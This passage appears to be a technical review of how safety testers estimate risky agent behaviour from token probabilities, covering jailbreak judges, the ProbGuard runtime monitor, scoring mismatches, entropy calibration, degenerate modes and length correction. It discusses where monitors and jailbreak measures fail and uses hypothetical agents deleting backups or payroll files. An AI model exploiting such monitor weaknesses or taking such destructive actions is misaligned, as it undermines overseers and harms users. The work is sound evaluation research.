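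The choice of judge similarly affects which texts count as harmful. While developing BOA, Lin and colleagues tried several judges on Llama 2 7B. The share of requests with a reported jailbreak was 35% with a simple word filter and 70% with the judge they adopted. They chose that judge because it gave the highest figure, but a higher figure could mean either that the judge guided the search better or that it flagged more harmless answers. Adding up the probabilities of many wordings does not correct errors about which wordings to include.

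### Grouping steps by abstract state

Outcomes describe only how a run ends. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) groups the intermediate steps so that a monitor can intervene before an agent does something unsafe. An expert writes a short list of yes-or-no questions, and the answers at any moment define an abstract state. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.

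The program then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In the example, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a transition probability of 16.85%. The program uses all the transition probabilities to calculate the chance that a run starting in any given state will ever reach an unsafe one. How the agent words its decision to turn on the stove doesn't affect the result. The method also doesn't need token probabilities, so it can work with closed models.

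The program multiplies transition probabilities, so it can estimate the probability of an outcome that never occurred in the recorded runs. This is useful for rare failures, but the estimate may depend heavily on how the program handles moves that are missing from those runs. Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every move that the rules of the domain allow. If four moves were possible from the first kitchen state, the estimate for turning on the stove would change only from 16.85% to 17.02%. A possible but unobserved move would get a probability of 1 in 188, or 0.53%, entirely from this adjustment. If that move were the dangerous one, the result would be weak evidence about the agent.

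In tests with a simulated household agent, the probabilities were useful. Without monitoring, 40.63% of runs were unsafe. When the program warned the agent each time its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 0.9, only 14.07% of runs were unsafe, though the share of completed tasks also fell, from 59.38% to 47.74%. There was weaker evidence that the estimates matched actual rates. In tests with a driving simulator, an alarm set to go off when the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 50% had a 75% false-positive rate on runs that remained safe. Wang and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs for each scenario, far fewer than they calculate a formal guarantee would usually need.

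Recording more runs would not correct a poor choice of states. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover states that leave out something important. Suppose the office agent chooses a plan at the start of each run. In 10% of runs it plans to delete the backup at the first warning about disk space, and in the rest it plans never to delete it. A tester records 100 runs with up to three warnings each. The ten runs with a deletion have one warning each and the other 90 have three, so the agent deletes the backup after 10 of 280 warnings, or 3.6%.

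If "disk warning" is a single state, the program will treat each warning as a new 3.6% risk. For a longer task with 30 warnings, it will predict a deletion in 66% of runs, although the true figure is still 10%. Adding a question about which plan the agent has chosen would fix this, if the tester could identify the plan from the agent's text. But each extra yes-or-no question can double the number of states, leaving fewer recorded runs for estimating each transition.

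## Do the probabilities stay accurate over long sequences?

Grouping runs by outcome accounts for the many wordings of one action, but any method that uses token probabilities also needs them to be accurate. A small error per token could become a large one over an agent's run of several thousand tokens. The probabilities are exact at any length when they describe the agent's own sampling, but they can be wrong when a tester uses the model to predict the behavior of something else, such as a human user, an employee, or a closed agent whose maker withholds its token probabilities.

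### When the scored model differs from the served one

The computed probabilities are exact only if they come from the same program that ran the agent. Companies usually run models on software built for speed, and a tester may compute the probabilities afterward with different software. Both programs load the same parameters but round and add numbers in different ways, so their probabilities differ slightly. Most measurements of this difference come from reinforcement learning research, where one program generates responses and another computes how to adjust the model.

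Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared two such programs on about 12 million tokens from each of two models. The gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), had a standard deviation of 0.10 for an ordinary model and 0.29 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, which changes the result much more than the rounding alone would.

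How much this alters a token's probability depends on how confident the model is. If d is the gap in log-odds and p is the token's probability in the scoring program, then

scored probability ÷ served probability = 1 + (1 − p) × (exp(d) − 1)

A gap of 0.29 changes the ratio by 0.3% when p is 0.99 and by 30% when p is 0.1. The measurements for the mixture-of-experts model follow the same pattern:

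| Probability of the token | Share of tokens | Typical gap in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 23% | 0.115 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 19% | 0.040 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 16% | 0.006 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 13% | 0.0007 |
| Above 0.999 | 29% | 0.00001 |

This is awkward for safety testers because rare actions tend to contain improbable tokens, but the effect on a cutoff is modest. In the earlier example, each step offers one common token with a probability of 0.9 and ten rare ones with 0.01 each. If the gaps are independent, over 1,000 tokens they typically add up to about 1 nat for the ordinary model and 3 nats for the mixture-of-experts model, so the run's probability is off by a factor of about 3 or 20, respectively. The log-probabilities of ordinary runs in that example already have a standard deviation of about 43 nats, so even a cutoff in the middle of that spread would put only about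 2% of runs on the wrong side. Exceptionally large gaps matter more, because a single token can occasionally move a run across a cutoff. The largest gap that Yu and colleagues found was 19.4 nats, which changes a token's odds by a factor of more than 200 million.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap over whole responses by having a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the number format that most developers use, the gap grew with the length of the response. It was about 24 times smaller in FP16, which takes up the same memory but stores numbers more precisely. *Relax* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 0.0122 to 0.0016 nats per token. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*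 (2025) describes rewritten low-level routines that eliminate the gap by giving identical probabilities in both programs.

A served model's probabilities also vary slightly from one run to the next, because a chip processes several users' requests together and the other requests affect the order of the arithmetic. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated the same prompts 50 times on four models. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but about 1% varied by as much as 5 points, mostly where the probability was between 0.1 and 0.9. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes the same fluctuation in commercial services, which may also send identical requests to different chips.

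Top-p sampling can magnify tiny differences between the program that runs the agent and the program that scores it. Suppose p is 0.9, and the two most probable tokens have a combined probability of 0.8999 in the running program and 0.9001 in the scoring program. The running program keeps a third token and the scoring program drops it. If the agent wrote that token, the scoring program gives the whole run a probability of zero. Qi and colleagues switched top-p sampling off for their comparison, so their figures don't include this problem. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, also changes the probabilities, so a tester has to score the same quantized version that users get. The simplest way to avoid these problems is to record each token's probability as the agent writes it.

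### What entropy calibration compares

A model that stands in for people is harder to check, because nobody knows the true probability of a long human text. Researchers can instead compare the model's entropy, which is its average negative log-probability on its own samples, with its log loss, which is the same average on real text. If the model wrote exactly as people do, the two would be equal. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed this comparison in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. A model is "entropy calibrated" if its entropy equals its log loss.

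The coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows how the comparison works. Four models predict it:

| Model's probability of heads | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Calibrated |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.441 | Entropy too high |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | Calibrated |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.470 | Entropy too low |

A model with too much entropy produces more variety than the real process does, and one with too little produces less. A mismatch proves that a model's probabilities are off, but a match doesn't prove that they are right, because the model that gives heads a probability of 0.50 passes the test even though it is badly wrong.

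### How far entropy can drift

During training, a model predicts each token from real text. When it generates, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Braverman and colleagues asked whether good predictions of single tokens guarantee realistic long texts. They measured the quality of the predictions by the model's KL divergence from the true distribution, ε, which is the amount per token by which its log loss exceeds the lowest possible value. (This ε has nothing to do with the ε in a likelihood budget.)

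Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, summarize the result as a limit on how far the entropy at step t can depart from the log loss:

ε + √(ε × t)

For a very accurate model with ε = 0.01, the departure can be at most 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 nats at the first token and 0.01 + 3.16 = 3.17 nats at the thousandth. These limits are derived mathematically, not measured, and the actual departure could be zero at both points.

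The summary also leaves out some terms. The original theorem is about the average over a text of T tokens, for a model that mixes in a little random noise, and it includes the vocabulary size M:

√(2ε × (T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε) ÷ T)

With ε = 0.01, T = 1,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the theorem's limit is about 48 nats per token. Entropy per token can't exceed the log of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 nats here, so the theorem rules out nothing at that length. With the same ε and vocabulary, it stops being informative after about 50 tokens. Braverman and colleagues add that no better limit is possible in general. Showing that a model predicts single tokens very well therefore guarantees almost nothing about its long outputs.

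They also measured the drift using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely choices for the next token. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own long outputs, a gap of 0.95 nats per token. For another early transformer, it rose from 28.1 to 34.7, a gap of 0.21 nats.

### Larger models and longer texts

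Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming contests. They used 5,000 examples for each model and type of text, prompted the model with 128 tokens of the human text, and let it write up to 1,024 more.

Log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning to the end of human text, but entropy rose as the models generated their own text. In Qwen2.5 14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles, excerpts with about 2.5 nats per token read well, and those with about 5 or more were incoherent.

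Larger models did only a little better on prose. The researchers fitted a scaling exponent, which describes how calibration error changes with model size. An exponent of −1 would mean that a model ten times as large has a tenth of the error, and 0 would mean that size makes no difference. Overall, the exponent was about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, but newer model families improved faster with size than older ones.

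| Type of text | Exponent in Llama 2 and Pythia | Exponent in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Reduction in error from a tenfold larger model, newer families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | 26% |
| Contest code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | 55% |

If error keeps falling with model size at the newer families' rates, a model would need to be about 50 million times as large to cut the error to a tenth for prose, and about 700 times as large for code.

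Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple theory. A model learns rare tokens poorly because it has seen them only once or so. If it happens to write one, it has to continue from unfamiliar text and may go off the rails. The chance of this at each step is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the amount of training data and α describes how quickly frequencies fall from common tokens to rare ones. For prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0, and more data hardly helps because it keeps bringing in new rare tokens. For the contest code α is 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured one. Three data sets are few for testing such a theory, as the researchers acknowledge.

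If the theory is right, the rising average combines texts that have derailed with texts that are as good as they were at the start. Suppose a model derails with a probability of 0.0002 at each token and then has 2 extra nats of entropy per token. After 1,000 tokens, 18% of its texts have derailed, which raises the average entropy by 0.36 nats.

Cao and colleagues generated text with the full models but computed its probabilities with versions quantized to 4 bits. When a different model scores the text, the average negative log probability is at least as high as the generating model's entropy, so the reported entropies may be somewhat too high. Quantization probably raised the log loss too, so its effect on the gap between entropy and log loss is unclear. The mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since Braverman and colleagues had already found one in older models.

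### Instruction tuning can cause the opposite error

People rarely see text become incoherent in this way, because developers seldom deploy a base model with unrestricted sampling. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. The temperature needed to remove the calibration error was about the same for small and large models. They also proved that a developer could in theory correct the entropy without raising log loss, by making tokens less likely when they tend to lead to erratic continuations. This isn't practical, because it would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

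Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, had the same two effects as a lower temperature. In the Qwen2.5 family, it changed the largest models most. It left them with too little entropy, so their output was less varied than human text, and they were worse at predicting that text. This matches what Li, Shi and colleagues had found in models trained on human feedback. Llama 3 was an exception because tuning seemed to increase its entropy error, but Cao and colleagues suspect that their software split the text into tokens incorrectly.

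Agents nearly always run on tuned models, so too little entropy is probably the more common error in agent tests. Decoding settings make this error worse. For example, the Qwen2.5 agents that Lin and colleagues tested use top-k sampling with k = 20, so a message from a real person gets a probability of zero if it contains even one token outside the model's top 20. Zero is correct for the agent, which would never write that message, but it can't be used to judge whether a person would.

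### Rare sentences and garbled ones

Entropy calibration compares averages, so it can't show which sequences a model gets wrong. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) checked individual sentences. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could calculate the true probability of any sentence in it. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

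The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because its average in log-probability, over sentences drawn from the true distribution, equals the KL divergence, which is above zero for any imperfect model. Rarer sentences also tend to be longer, so errors add up over more tokens.

The model gave too little probability to unusual but well-formed sentences, and the missing probability went to nonsense. LeBrun and colleagues garbled each test sentence with up to 30 random changes, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. After the first few changes, the model gave the garbled sentences more probability than they had in the artificial language.

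More training data reduced the shortfall at first, but the improvement had leveled off by 30 million sentences. A model trained repeatedly on the same million sentences matched their true probabilities almost perfectly but still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences, so testing it only on its training sentences would have hidden the error. The experiment shows that such errors can occur, but it provides no estimate of their size in current models or over long runs, because its models were no larger than GPT-2 Large and its sentences were no longer than 128 tokens.

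### What each error does to a cutoff

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a person might plausibly have written a text, and accepts any text at least 10⁻⁴ times as probable as a typical text of the same length generated by the model. In log probability, the cutoff is 9.2 nats below the model's typical text. If the model is entropy calibrated, typical human text is also 9.2 nats above the cutoff at every length. The table shows what happens if the model's entropy is off by an average of 0.2 nats per token, about the smallest gap that Braverman and colleagues measured.

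| Tokens | Typical human text relative to the cutoff, entropy too high | Typical human text relative to the cutoff, entropy too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 nats above | 7 nats above |
| 46 | 18 nats above | At the cutoff |
| 100 | 29 nats above | 11 nats below |
| 1,000 | 209 nats above | 191 nats below |

If the model's entropy is too high, the cutoff admits texts far less probable than what people typically write. If it is too low, as in a heavily tuned model, the cutoff excludes typical human text after 46 tokens. The tester could fix both problems by setting the cutoff from a sample of human text instead of the model's own. Braverman and colleagues' theoretical correction has a similar effect. It raises the probability of every whole sequence to the same power and rescales the results, so sequences of equal length keep their ranking and only the cutoff has to change.

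The errors that LeBrun and colleagues found can reverse which of two sequences ranks as more probable, and moving the cutoff doesn't fix that. For example, a rare but sensible sequence of commands might have a true log-probability of −40 and a garbled one −45, while the model assigns −46 to the sensible sequence and −43 to the garbled one. Any cutoff that admits the sensible sequence then also admits the garbled one. A tester who scored a closed agent's commands with an open model could therefore exclude an unusual but competent way of causing harm and keep commands that don't run.

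The probabilities are still correct for the agent's own sampling. If an agent's entropy rises late in a run, the agent has become more erratic, and its low sequence probabilities reflect that. But Lin and colleagues' baseline depends mainly on the most probable openings, so derailed runs barely lower it. A run with 2 extra nats per token is 200 nats less probable after another 100 tokens, which puts it far below the budget's cutoff. In the example with a derailing probability of 0.0002, the budget could discard nearly all the derailed runs, which make up 18% of the total and may be the ones a safety tester most needs to see.

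### Runs with tool calls

Braverman, Cao, LeBrun and their colleagues studied prose, contest code and single sentences, but not an agent's tool calls. The probabilities could be more or less accurate for tool calls than for the text they studied. Tool calls resemble code, for which larger models improved faster. But LeBrun and colleagues found larger errors when the artificial language was more predictable, and tool calls are usually more predictable than prose. The environment's responses also interrupt the agent's own text. A correct file listing might return a drifting agent to familiar text, while an error message after a malformed command might move it further away.

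A tester could measure the drift by computing the entropy of the agent's own tokens at each turn, which would show whether the agent becomes more erratic during a run. To find out whether the model's probabilities also describe people, the tester would need to compute its log loss on recorded commands from employees doing the same tasks with the same tools. With enough of those records, the tester could count common actions directly. The model's probabilities would then be most useful for actions too rare to appear in the records, where they are also hardest to check.

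## Are the most probable sequences ordinary ones?

A likelihood budget keeps only the sequences with the highest probabilities. That makes sense only if those sequences resemble what the model normally generates, and the most probable ones often don't. In machine translation, for example, the most probable output can be an empty string.

### The empty translation

A translation model reads a sentence in one language and gives probabilities to sentences in another. Developers used to assume that a good model's most probable translation was also its best. They looked for it with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations and extends each by one token at a time. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, called the mode, because it may drop the partial translation that leads to it.

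Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. The search extends one partial translation at a time and drops it once its probability falls below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. This can't discard the most probable translation, because adding tokens never raises a translation's probability. For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences in a test set, the most probable German translation was the empty string, meaning that the model stops before writing a word. This happened for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

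Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact modes (the model's most probable outputs) scored 2.1. Beam search missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, which is largely why its translations were usable. Even with a stronger model, the mode was empty for 25.8% of the sentences. The ranking just below the mode can also be odd. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable outputs for one sentence, with the empty string first and the best translation tenth.

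Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how often such models produce an empty string. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On sentences not used in training, the models produced at least one empty string for 7.2% to 29.1% of inputs, depending on the languages. For those inputs, an average of only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty.

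An output this rare can still be the mode if every other output is rarer. For 3.3% to 37.0% of the same inputs, all 1,000 samples were different. Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary" and recommend judging a model by its samples as a group. In their tests, the samples matched human translations in length and word use better than beam search outputs did.

They also tried choosing the sample that was most similar, on average, to the others. With 30 samples per sentence, this did about as well as beam search overall. An empty string scores low by this rule because it resembles none of the other samples. A tester could use the same rule to find an agent's ordinary runs, but a rare unsafe run would also score low, so the tester couldn't use it to decide which rare runs to count.

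### Why the top of the ranking is odd

Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the empty outputs to the model. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source. So the model favored short outputs in general, not just empty ones.

Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, tried to find out where such errors enter. Nobody can list every sentence in a real language, so they built artificial languages with a vocabulary of seven tokens and at most ten tokens per sequence, which allows about 12 million sequences. They measured "mode recovery cost", which is how far down one probability ranking they had to go to find all the top sequences of another. For example, if the true language's 200 most probable sequences are all in the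 model's top 1,000, and the lowest of them is ranked 1,000th, the cost is 1,000.

Some of the truly most probable sequences dropped down the ranking before any training, because a random training set doesn't reproduce the true frequencies exactly. Training made this drop much worse for languages that combined regular patterns with random exceptions, which the researchers consider closest to real data. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rank the wrong sequences as most probable, but its languages were tiny and its networks were of an older type than today's language models.

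Eikema and Aziz offer a different explanation, which applies even to a perfect model. They argue that the mode is only one of a vast number of outputs, like the all-heads run of the biased coin, and that we can infer little about the others from it. But this doesn't explain why the mode is an empty string rather than a dull but correct sentence. Aboulalaâ adds that a text in which every word is as predictable as possible contains almost no information, so it tends to be short, repetitive or bland.

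*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) attributes the high probability of the empty string to small faults in the training data. Suppose a sentence has 40 places where either of two wordings would do, so it has about a trillion valid translations, each with a probability of about 10⁻¹². Suppose also that one training example in a million has a blank translation. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give the blank a probability of 10⁻⁶, a million times that of any valid translation. The blank would be the most probable output, even though 999,999 samples in a million would be valid.

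More generally, if a sentence has N equally likely valid outputs and M equally likely bad ones, a bad output becomes the mode when the share of bad examples in the training data exceeds

M ÷ (M + N)

Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely valid translations and ten equally likely bad outputs. A bad output is then the most probable one if bad outputs make up more than a third of the training examples. With a trillion valid translations and one bad output, that threshold falls to about one in a trillion, so cleaning the data would hardly help. For the threshold to be this low, the bad outputs have to be few and repetitive, as blanks and copies of the input are.

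Varied errors have the opposite effect, making the most probable sequence better than a typical one. Suppose writers have a 10% chance of misspelling each word of a 100-word story, and they misspell words in many different ways. The average story has ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none, yet the most probable story has perfect spelling. The most probable sequence can therefore be much worse or much better than a typical one.

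These explanations are compatible, and there is evidence for more than one. Yoshida and colleagues found that the empty string was more often a Chinese-to-English model's most probable translation for longer sentences, even though the empty string's probability fell with length. They would expect this if the number of valid translations grows faster with length than the probability of the empty string shrinks. But a second model, trained to finish five-sentence stories, gave the empty string a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000 despite much cleaner training data, which they attribute to model error.

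### Modes of a larger model

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches on three versions of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. Two of them, Alpaca and Guanaco, had been trained to follow instructions, and the base version had not. Each version received the same 1,000 instructions.

| Version | Instructions with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty reply |
|---|---|---|
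| LLaMA-7B (base) | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

Training on complete answers made empty modes much less common, so they may be rare in today's agents. But Alpaca, Guanaco and the base model also had odd modes that the smaller translation and story models did not. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and the base model's often repeated the prompt. When the base model's mode was sensible, the instruction was usually a factual question with one right answer. The mode was more often empty for open-ended requests, which allow many good answers.

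For the translation and story models, the researchers then searched for the most probable output of a given length. These are the results for a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand:

| Required length | Most probable translation | Chance of sampling it |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 4 tokens | Four people died | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 tokens | In Thailand, four people died. | 1 in 32,000 |
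| 12 tokens | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 1 in 15,000 |

When the exact length was fixed and allowed enough tokens for a complete sentence, the modes were nearly always fluent and relevant. Stahlberg and Byrne's result seems to conflict with this because they set only a minimum length, which still let the search choose a translation that was too short.

Yoshida and colleagues could run this search only up to 12 tokens, and they did not run it on LLaMA-7B. Fixing the length also wouldn't remove a mode that copies the prompt, because a copy can be as long as a real answer. For LLaMA-7B, they used an approximate search guided by a second model trained to predict the quality of the finished answer. Human raters preferred the guided search's answers 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. The improvement came from adding a separate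 prediction of quality to the model's own probabilities.

### When probability goes with correctness

An odd mode would matter less if probability were a good guide to quality among other sequences. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested this with 14 models of up to about 8 billion parameters, eight decoding methods and six sets of questions covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Whether more probable answers were more often correct depended on which answers they compared.

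| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to different questions in one set | More probable answers were usually more often correct |
| Different answers to one question | No consistent relationship |
| Different settings of one decoding method | Settings that raised probability lowered accuracy about as often as they raised it |
| Different decoding methods | Methods that raised probability did not reliably raise accuracy |

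Probability predicted correctness best when comparing answers to different questions, especially in mathematics. The relationship was mostly positive for models trained beyond the base stage. Base models varied more, and on the instruction-following set their more probable answers were less often correct. The relationship was also stronger where a model was more accurate overall. Part of it may reflect difficulty, since hard problems often need longer solutions, which have lower probabilities.

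A likelihood budget instead compares alternative trajectories for the same task. The closest match is Zenn and Geiping's comparison of 32 answers to each question. The correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, and only the mathematics set had a positive average. They were more positive for questions that the model usually answered correctly. When the researchers combined answers by voting, giving more probable answers more weight often did worse than counting each answer equally.

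Incorrect behavior can still be realistic, because a model can make an ordinary mistake. But these results give little support to a tester's assumption that the more probable of two trajectories is the more sensible one.

### Stops, refusals and loops in agent runs

The same arithmetic should apply to agents, which can complete most tasks in many ways but have only a few ways to do nothing, such as stopping at once, giving a stock refusal or repeating the same tool call. A repeated call can become very probable because each repetition makes the next more likely. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read documents, describes this effect for repeated phrases.

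Suppose an office agent has to tidy a disk in 20 tool calls and can usually choose among five equally suitable calls at each step. It makes a given first call with a probability of 0.2 and repeats it with a probability of only 0.01. The next three repetitions have probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the remaining 15 have 0.97 each. With invented figures for stopping and refusing, the ranking is:

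| Run | Probability of exactly this run |
|---|---|
| Gives a stock refusal | 0.001 |
| Makes the same call 20 times | 0.00024 |
| Stops at once | 0.0001 |
| Any one ordinary run of 20 calls | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The agent produces one of the three odd runs only 0.13% of the time, but each is billions of times as probable as any single ordinary run. A search that explored complete runs from most to least probable would reach all three before any run that does useful work.

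The loop could also determine whether a likelihood budget includes the agent's normal behavior, because the budget's baseline depends mainly on the most probable sequences. The loop alone would raise the baseline for 20-call runs to at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁸. With ε at 10⁻⁴, every ordinary run would be at least 500 times too improbable to be included. A tester who estimated the baseline from 1,000 runs would have a 21% chance of seeing the loop. If it didn't appear, the estimated baseline would be about 10⁻¹⁴, and all the ordinary runs would be included.

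If the repeated call is malformed, the loop might also improve the agent's safety score, since invalid calls count as safe. Lin and colleagues do not report how probable such paths were or what the most probable trajectories looked like.

The claim that such runs are the most probable ones for real agents is an inference, because Stahlberg and Byrne, and Yoshida and colleagues, computed exact modes for translations, story endings and single replies, not for agent trajectories. An exact search over a run of thousands of tokens would be far harder, since searching the translation model's outputs at a fixed length already took too much computation beyond 12 tokens.

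The closest evidence concerns loops in long written reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that every open reasoning model it tested on competition mathematics fell into loops at low temperatures. One small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. A greedy response isn't necessarily the most probable sequence, but these results show that always choosing probable tokens can lead to repetition instead of progress.

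Models also repeat themselves without a search for probable text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that when models wrote with almost no prompt, 6.8% of the outputs contained degenerate text, often long repeated phrases. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. If an agent loops this often, testers should count the loops as part of its behavior.

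Decoding settings change how likely an agent is to produce odd runs. Top-p sampling would usually exclude an immediate stop with a probability of one in 10,000, so the agent could not produce it. A low temperature makes loops more likely, because it raises the probability of repetitions that are already probable. The exact searches used the models' unmodified probabilities, so a deployed agent's most probable sequences could be quite different from the ones those searches found.

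### A cutoff for the far tail

A defender of likelihood budgets could accept all this and reply that a trajectory only has to be above the cutoff to count, not among the most probable. The cutoff would admit a few loops and refusals, but it would also admit ordinary runs and exclude only text that no working agent is likely to write.

There is good evidence that very low probability signals poor output. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a log-probability threshold to separate good answers from bad ones. Accuracy at this task rose quickly as they raised the threshold to −2.5, then leveled off. Accuracy fell once the threshold passed −1 because a threshold that strict rejects many correct answers, so the fall doesn't mean that the most probable answers were worse. Shi and colleagues conclude that probability works as a lower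 bound on quality but not as something to maximize.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, describe earlier studies that found a similar pattern, in which text quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls. In their examples, a model's entropy drops below the normal range when it starts repeating itself and rises well above that range when it writes gibberish. A lower bound on probability would exclude the gibberish but not the repetition.

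The chance of sampling an implausible token also grows with the length of the text, and one such token can derail everything after it. Aboulalaâ calculates that if a model gives implausible tokens 3% of its probability at each step, a 500-token text written under unrestricted sampling will almost certainly contain at least one.

Zenn and Geiping's results don't contradict this. They drew their repeated answers at a temperature of 0.25, which makes improbable tokens very rare, so their comparison included few extremely improbable answers.

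The reply therefore justifies some lower limit, but not one as strict as Lin and colleagues' cutoff. An ε of 10⁻⁴ allows a trajectory to be 9.2 nats below the baseline in total, which is less than 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. In the Wikipedia continuations that Cao, Valiant and Liang examined, readable and incoherent excerpts differed by about 2.5 nats per token, or 2,500 nats over the same length. A limit meant to remove only gibberish could be hundreds of nats below a typical run, whereas Lin and colleagues' cutoff can be above a typical run.

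A limit that low would rarely exclude normal behavior, but it would also add little to a safety test, because top-k and top-p sampling already remove many of the least probable tokens and most harmful commands are as fluent as harmless ones. Poor output can also be dangerous. If an agent loses track of its task and writes a delete command with a misplaced wildcard, the command's low probability correctly indicates a mistake, but the command may still run and erase the wrong files.

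## Does correcting for length repair the measure?

Lin and colleagues' cutoff already accounts for probabilities shrinking with length, and they call the baseline in their single-response paper "length-normalized". But the baseline depends mainly on the most probable openings, so the cutoff can still exclude most ordinary long runs. Other length corrections avoid this problem but have different ones.

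### Ways to correct for length

The most common correction is the average log-probability per token:

(1/n) × log P(x₁, …, xₙ)

The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is easier to interpret. If it is 0.9, the run is as probable as one of the same length in which every token has a probability of 0.9.

Translation researchers also used milder corrections, called length penalties. One divides the log-probability by n^α, where α lies between 0 (no correction) and 1 (a full average). Another adds a fixed bonus for every token. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line that predicts a score from output length, then subtracts the prediction. For a log-probability, this is the same as adding a constant and a per-token bonus whose size is estimated from data.

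A tester can also leave the score unchanged and change the cutoff. The tester samples the agent many times, collects the log-probabilities of runs of equal length, and sets the cutoff at a chosen percentile, such as the median or the 1st percentile.

### What averaging does to rare steps and loops

Averaging over tokens does stop the empty translation from outranking a complete one. In Yoshida and colleagues' example of the Thai headline, the empty output had a probability of 1 in 2,700, and a complete 12-token translation had only 1 in 15,000. The geometric mean probability per token is about 0.45 for the complete translation, about 0.10 for the four-token "Four people died", and 0.0004 for the empty output, which consists only of the token that ends the text. An agent that stops immediately would drop to the bottom of the ranking in the same way.

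The cost is that a single decisive step can almost disappear. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens, of which 499 have a probability of 0.9 and one, the token that selects the payroll backup for deletion, has a probability of one in a million. That token makes the run 900,000 times less probable than it would be with another 0.9 in its place. Yet the geometric mean falls only from 0.900 to 0.876. How far it falls depends on how much else the agent writes:

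| Tokens in the run | Geometric mean with one token at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.228 |
| 50 | 0.684 |
| 500 | 0.876 |
| 5,000 | 0.898 |

With a cutoff of 0.85, a tester would exclude the deletion if the agent wrote 50 tokens and include it if the agent wrote 500. An agent that reasons at length before acting would therefore seem more plausible than one that takes the same action without comment. The tester could look at the least probable token instead, but an unusual surname or file name can be just as improbable as a dangerous choice.

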